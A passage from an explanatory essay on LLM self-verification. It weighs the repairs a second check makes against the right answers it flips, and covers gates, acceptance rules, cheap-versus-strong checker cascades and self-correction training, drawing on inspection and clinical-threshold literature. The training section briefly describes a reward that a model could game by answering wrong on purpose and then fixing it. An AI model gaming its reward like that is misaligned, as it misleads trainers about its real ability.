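Larger groups need fewer verdicts but lose more work with each error. With the measured values of ε and *k*, total work is lowest at a group size of about 3.8. Zhao and colleagues' rule gave a group size of four before the final test. In that test, 99 of 100 chains of 16 steps succeeded, and the chains took 25.2 attempts on average. An unchecked chain takes 16 attempts, and about half of the unchecked chains in a separate set succeeded.

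The verifier in that test was a program with the necessary constants worked out in advance, so it raised no false alarms. A verifier that rejected 10% of correct groups would increase the work by about 11%, because each false alarm would discard four good steps.

### Older versions of the same calculation

Factories also have to decide when a check is worth its cost. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave an all-or-none rule. If inspecting a part costs *k*₁ and letting a defective part through costs *k*₂, a factory should inspect every part when the share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂ and none when it is below.

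Deming's rule assumes an inspector who never spoils a good part. Our formula reduces to it when *r* is 1 and *h* is 0. With flips included, the check pays only if the share of wrong answers is above

(*c* + *hD*) / (*rG* + *hD*)

In the running example, that threshold is 8.1%. If the check never flipped a right answer, the threshold would be *c*/(*rG*), or 1.25%. For any model with an error rate between 1.25% and 8.1%, someone who ignored flips would check every answer when it would be better to check none.

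Later work on inspection allowed for mistakes. *The Economic Effects of Inspector Error on Attribute Sampling Plans* (Bennett, Case and Schmidt, 1974) considered inspectors who reject good items and inspectors who pass bad ones. When an inspector rejects a good part, the factory loses at most the part's price. A harmful flip is worse because it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Medicine comes closer, since a false positive can lead a doctor to treat a healthy patient. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) gave the lowest probability of disease at which a test is worth doing. Their threshold has the same form as the one above, with the false-positive rate times the harm of needless treatment in place of *hD*, the detection rate times the benefit of treatment in place of *rG*, and the test's own risk in place of *c*. A biopsy can injure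 a patient whatever its result. Pauker and Kassirer also gave an upper threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, offer a way to choose the price ratio. They define the net benefit of a diagnostic model as

true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

where *n* is the number of patients and *q* is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment. Someone who would accept treatment at a 10% chance of disease is treating one needless treatment as a ninth as bad as one missed case.

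We can ask the same question about a changed answer: if the change must be either a repair or a flip, how likely must a repair be before we would accept the change? Someone who says 50% has a λ of 1, while 80% corresponds to a λ of 4 and 90% to a λ of 9. People may find this question easier than saying directly how bad a flip is.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation Bias*, asked 26 general practitioners to choose prescriptions for 20 invented cases, then showed them computer advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. After seeing the advice, the doctors corrected 13.1% of all their prescriptions but changed 5.2% from right to wrong, about a tenth of those they had originally got right. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. There were about 2.5 corrections for each harmful flip, so the advice would do net harm only if the average flip did more than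 2.5 times as much harm as the average correction did good.

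## How can flips be reduced without losing the repairs?

A check that does net harm when it runs on every answer may still be worthwhile if the system uses it selectively. A gate chooses which answers to check, so fewer checks run. An acceptance rule acts after the check, so it doesn't reduce the number of checks, but it can compare the original answer with the second one. A gate can't do this because the second answer doesn't exist yet.

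The earlier example, with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, shows the trade-off. Each repair saves $10, each flip costs $10, and each check costs 5 cents. Suppose a gate sends 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones to the checker, which repairs and flips them at the same rates as before.

| Policy | Checks | Repairs | Flips | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, accept every change | 1,000 | 40 | 27 | +$80 |
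| Gate | 260 | 32 | 5.4 | +$253 |
| Acceptance rule that lets through the same changes | 1,000 | 32 | 5.4 | +$216 |
| Acceptance rule that blocks 90% of flips and 10% of repairs | 1,000 | 36 | 2.7 | +$283 |

If the gate and an acceptance rule lead to the same changes, the gate is better by the $37 it saves on checks. But an acceptance rule can use more information, and here a modest improvement in which changes it accepts is worth more than $37.

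### A gate that looks for repairs

Dip and colleagues built a gate called SEVRA for Qwen3-4B, the small model whose always-check results appeared earlier. After the model's first attempt, the gate computes a score from facts that are available without the right answer:

- whether the attempt finished or hit its length limit, and how many tokens it used
- whether it took an extra call to extract a final answer
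- rough estimates of the problem's difficulty, its need for checking and how many constraints it contains

If the score reaches a threshold, the model runs specific tests on its answer. Otherwise the first answer stands.

To train the gate, the researchers ran the check on 2,000 competition problems and labelled each one by whether the check had repaired a wrong answer. Right answers therefore all get the same label, whether or not the check flips them. The gate learns to predict repairs, and it avoids flips only because right answers rarely look like wrong answers that the check would repair.

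The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 400 problems held out from training, which gives a flip the same weight as a repair (λ = 1). An operator who considers flips worse than that could set λ higher and choose the threshold that maximises repairs minus λ times flips. This would need more data, because at the flip rate in the full set, 400 problems would contain only about five flips.

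The simplest version of the gate is a logistic regression on the features above. Two others are small language models that also read the problem and the attempt. On MATH500, the results were as follows, with repairs calculated from the published accuracies and flips:

| Policy | Answers checked | Accuracy | Repairs (share of all answers) | Flips (share of all answers) | Checking tokens per problem |
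|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 100% | 75.5% | 18.7% | 2.2% | 3,812 |
| Logistic gate | 45.0% | 75.9% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 2,719 |
| Language-model gate (1.7 billion parameters) | 48.2% | 76.3% | 18.3% | 1.0% | 2,791 |
| Perfect choice of the same number of answers | 48.2% | 77.7% | 18.7% | 0% | 1,807 |

The larger gate prevented more than half of the flips and lost only about two of the 94 repairs. It skipped more than half of the checks but saved only 26.8% of the checking tokens, so the skipped checks must have been shorter than average. The drop in flips is very unlikely to be due to chance (p-value below 0.001), but the 0.8-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance (p-value 0.103).

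Much of this may come from one feature, whether the token limit cut the attempt short. A rule that checked only the cut-off attempts would have scored about 75.7%, within a point of either gate, going by the separate results for finished and unfinished attempts. Dip and colleagues describe their gate as a way of responding to the state of an attempt and don't claim that it detects errors in reasoning. A gate like this will do little for a system whose answers nearly always finish.

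Rules based only on the problem's estimated difficulty or need for checking did much worse. They sent 91.4% of the answers to the checker and left the flip rate at 2.2%.

### What zero flips means

The researchers then applied the gate unchanged to GSM8K. It checked 3.0% of the 1,319 answers, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5%, and no right answer flipped. Checking every answer had caused about 16 flips.

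That zero is good evidence about the whole system, which started with 1,232 right answers and lost none, but weak evidence about the checker. Of the roughly 40 answers the checker saw, 38 were probably the ones cut short, and only six of those were right to begin with. With no flips among six right answers, the checker's harm rate could still be as high as 39%. The zero is due to the gate, which kept the checker from seeing nearly all the right answers.

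Doubling the token limit on the first attempt, as described earlier, gave accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the gate's on both tests. It also used fewer total tokens per problem, 5,124 against 7,104 on MATH500 and 1,157 against 1,335 on GSM8K. Dip and colleagues conclude that operators should tune the first attempt before adding a gated check.

The paper lists the longer attempt's flip rate as zero, which is true by definition because there is no second answer. But after an operator raises the limit, the system will still get some questions wrong that it used to get right. The paper doesn't count these, but it gives a 95% interval for the accuracy gain on GSM8K, from 0.15 to 2.12 points. The width of a paired interval depends on how many answers changed in each direction, and this one implies that about 30 wrong answers became right and about 15 right ones became wrong. So the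 longer attempt lost about as many right answers as checking everything did, and it came out ahead because it gained twice as many.

If a service's users already rely on the short answers, those 15 flips are as disruptive as any others. In a new service, nobody has seen the short answers, so only the total counts. The result also doesn't rule out using both methods. Even with the longer limit, 22.8% of MATH500 attempts were cut short, so a gated check might still add something, though the researchers didn't test that combination.

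### Why a gate has two baselines

A gate is useful only if it beats both never checking and always checking, because both of those are available without training anything. Zhang gives a formula for each comparison:

gain over never checking = (repairs let through − flips let through) / all answers

gain over always checking = (flips blocked − repairs blocked) / all answers

A gate can look much better than it is unless it is compared with both always revising and never revising. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a gate raised accuracy from 17.4% to 43.6%, but always revising reached 43.0%, so the gate itself contributed 0.6 points. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Corr2Cause, the gate scored 80.5%, about 40 points above always revising but 1.2 points below never revising, which scored 81.7%.

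Zhang's gates use the model's confidence, the format of its answer and the length of its output, all measured before the second pass. The best result was for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Always revising cut its accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but with the gate, accuracy rose to 86.0% instead. The gate let through 276 repairs and 106 flips. If those counts come from the same run as the accuracies, always revising must have caused at least 554 flips, and the gate blocked at least 448 of them.

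The worst result was for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause. Always revising raised its accuracy by 27.6 points, from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%, presumably because the gate blocked all or nearly all revisions. A gate can match always revising if its threshold is low enough to let every revision through. This failure therefore seems to come from a badly chosen threshold, and doesn't show that useful revisions were impossible to predict.

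Zhang reports flips and repairs with and without a gate for five combinations of model and test. The last column is the number of repairs blocked for each flip blocked. If compute is ignored, the gate is better than always revising only when λ is above that number.

| Model and test | Flips: always revise → gate | Repairs: always revise → gate | Repairs blocked per flip blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
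| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 44 → 24 | 381 → 369 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 40 → 17 | 96 → 81 | 0.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 49 → 30 | 213 → 191 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 44 → 43 | 130 → 127 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 50 → 33 | 301 → 138 | 9.6 |

A team that weighs flips and repairs equally should use the first two gates and drop the other three. At a λ of 2, it should keep the third as well. (Zhang couldn't confirm that the counts with and without a gate cover exactly the same questions, though they fit the reported accuracies.)

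Across the panel, gates beat both baselines in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also tried choosing, for each model and test, whether to never revise, always revise or use the gate. The chosen policy still left accuracy below the model's starting level in 10 of the 82 cases. Zhang calls all these results exploratory, because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to tune it. If some weren't, the true success rate is probably lower.

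### Choosing after the check

Acceptance rules include Zhang's KEEP or CHANGE declaration and the guard by Gao and colleagues, which accepted a new program only if it passed extra tests. Where no such tests exist, voting can serve a similar purpose, because a new answer replaces the first only if it wins a vote among several attempts.

Dip and colleagues tried voting on CommonsenseQA, where running specific tests on every answer had done net harm. The model answered each question five times, and they kept the most common answer. Compared with a single answer, voting made about 42 repairs and 19 flips among 1,221 questions, whereas the tests had made 22 repairs and 73 flips. Voting used 11,343 tokens per question, about five times as many as a single answer.

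At least one of the sampled answers was right on 85.2% of the questions, while the vote scored 78.4%. A better rule for choosing among the same answers could gain up to 6.8 points.

### Calling a stronger checker only when in doubt

A system may have a weak checker that uses few resources but makes mistakes, and a strong one that uses more but rarely does. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when to use each. The weak checker gives every answer a score from 0 to 1. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong checker, whose verdict it treats as correct.

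The thresholds follow from the costs if the score is calibrated, meaning that a share *w* of the answers with score *w* are right. Suppose the stronger check costs $1, accepting a wrong answer costs $10 and rejecting a right one costs $5. On average, accepting costs 10(1 − *w*) dollars and rejecting costs 5*w* dollars. Accepting is cheapest when *w* is above 0.9, rejecting is cheapest when it is below 0.2, and the stronger check is cheapest in between. If the stronger check cost $4, it would never be worth using.

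Calibration isn't enough. If 80% of answers are right, a checker that scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The cheap checker saves money only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1.

Real scores are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give a method that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The operator sets a limit on each kind of mistake, such as rejecting at most 5% of right answers without a stronger check. Whenever the stronger checker finds that an answer is right, the lower threshold drops by 0.95 of a step if the answer's score was below it, and rises by 0.05 of a step otherwise. These movements balance when 5% of right answers score below the threshold. The upper threshold works the same way with wrong answers.

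The system calls the stronger checker in doubtful cases, and also at random on a few of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. Without the random calls, it would never learn about its mistakes. Because these calls are rare, it takes larger steps after each one to compensate.

The limit on rejected right answers is the useful part for reducing harmful flips, because it also caps the flips that begin with a false alarm. If the stronger checker also makes mistakes, its false alarms add to those the limit allows.

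In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model proposed one digit at a time. Sending every digit to the stronger checker solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, while the weaker checker alone solved 33.6%. With both limits at 1%, the method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest competition problems, where the weaker checker's scores were less decisive. There the method reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when the stronger checker was always used.

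A proof shows that the method keeps error rates near their limits whatever questions arrive, but the guaranteed margin can be wide. Suppose the system sends 10% of its confident decisions to the stronger checker and uses a step of 0.05. After 1,000 right answers, the proof guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the share of them rejected is within 35 percentage points of the limit. Narrowing that margin to three points takes about 100,000 right answers.

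Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, found that the method missed its limits by wide margins on short streams of questions. They set both limits at 20% and used two small Qwen models as checkers, first separately and then together in a method they designed. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers accepted, then the share of right answers rejected.

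| Questions | 1.5-billion-parameter checker | 3-billion-parameter checker | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77%, 8% | 58%, 8% | 16%, 19% |
| Logic puzzles | 56%, 16% | 84%, 2% | 18%, 20% |
| Trivia | 40%, 4% | 33%, 17% | 20%, 20% |
| Algebra | 48%, 46% | 26%, 56% | 14%, 11% |

The combined method learns which checker to use as the stream changes. It also adds a second signal, the share of the other attempts at the same question that gave the same answer. That signal may explain much of the improvement, because on MATH the two checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. Hajihashemi and Shen don't test the two changes separately.

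The algebra results also show that a false alarm can matter little when a rejection only leads to another attempt. The larger checker by itself rejected 56% of right algebra answers, but the system still got 93.8% of the problems right because it had five candidate answers to each.

### Putting a limit on false alarms

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) set a limit on false alarms and ask how many wrong answers a checker can catch without exceeding it. The checker screens mathematical proofs, and people review only the proofs it passes, so a false alarm can discard a rare correct proof.

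Raising the threshold for rejection reduces false alarms, but it also lets more errors through. Asking the same model for more verdicts and counting votes soon stops helping, because it only measures the model's existing judgment more precisely. Nie and colleagues split proof checking into two stages. A model first divides the proof into parts and proposes possible errors in each part and in the whole. It then examines each proposed error 16 times, judging each time whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The checker rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts reaches a threshold for any one error.

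The table shows the share of wrong proofs that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones:

| Proofs | Votes on the whole proof | Two stages | Two stages, trained second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The second stage is aimed at invented faults, like the one that made the solver lose its 17 circles. It is also meant to prevent a checker from rejecting an answer over a real fault that doesn't make it wrong. Nie and colleagues ran their method with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision, but a checker that rejected a result for any real mistake would have rejected all 11.

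The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same proofs they used to measure the results. An operator would have to set the threshold using earlier proofs, and the false-alarm rate on new ones could exceed 5%.

How low should the limit be? If every flip begins with a false alarm, checking can't do net harm, ignoring its price, as long as the false-alarm rate is no higher than

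(1 − *a*)*r* / (λ*a*)

With 90% of answers right at first and a repair rate *r* of 40%, checking breaks even at a flip rate of 4.4% if λ is 1 and 1.5% if λ is 3. With 95% right at first, the break-even rates are 2.1% and 0.7%. So even a 5% limit on false alarms may be too loose for an accurate model. Tightening the limit also tends to lower *r*, because the checker then catches fewer errors. The limit is cautious, though, because many false alarms never become flips.

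### Training models to correct themselves

Gates, thresholds and acceptance rules leave the model unchanged, but training can change how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, depending on what the training rewards.

If a model earns one point for a correct final answer, it can get that point by answering correctly the first time and repeating itself, so it may never learn to correct mistakes. Adding a one-point bonus for a repair and a one-point penalty for a flip makes both matter more. A repair then earns 2, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0 and a flip earns −1. But the model can now earn the most by deliberately giving a wrong answer and then fixing it, so training also has to keep the first answer accurate. Making the flip penalty larger than the repair bonus can discourage flips more strongly.

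Two well-known earlier methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards like these. Zhang summarises SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues) as teaching models to correct their answers over several turns, and S²R (Ma and colleagues) as training models to verify and correct their work using signals about the final outcome and the steps towards it.

Models trained to recheck their answers can still flip many right ones. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about audio to recheck itself partway through its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let me listen again". In 1,132 responses containing such a phrase, another model identified the answer reached just before it. Rechecking repaired 99 of 408 wrong answers and flipped 56 of 724 right ones, a harm rate of 7.7%. The net gain of 43 answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would vanish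 at a λ of about 1.8. The paper doesn't report a comparison with the model before training, so we can't tell whether training made flips rarer.

Training can also improve repairs on one task and not on another. The method in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), which trains models on their own outputs, raised Olmo-3-7B's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one from about 29% to about 51% on the science problems used in training. Ordinary fine-tuning left that chance unchanged. On programming problems, the same method lowered it for Qwen3-8B. A higher repair rate doesn't by itself mean better judgement, since a model can get one by reversing nearly every answer, as the Llama2-7B model had learned to do.

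The clearest evidence that training a checker can reduce its false alarms without making it miss more errors comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained the checker in the second stage of their method to recognise serious errors. Every objection to a correct proof counted as a false alarm, however plausible it sounded. An objection to a wrong proof counted as serious only if an untrained copy of the model that could see the reference answer agreed in at least three of five attempts. Before training, the checker couldn't catch any wrong Putnam proofs without also rejecting at least one correct proof. Afterwards it caught 85.8% of them while rejecting no correct ones. The gain was smaller on research problems, from 50.4% to 57.8%, and on Hard2Verify the trained checker did slightly worse.
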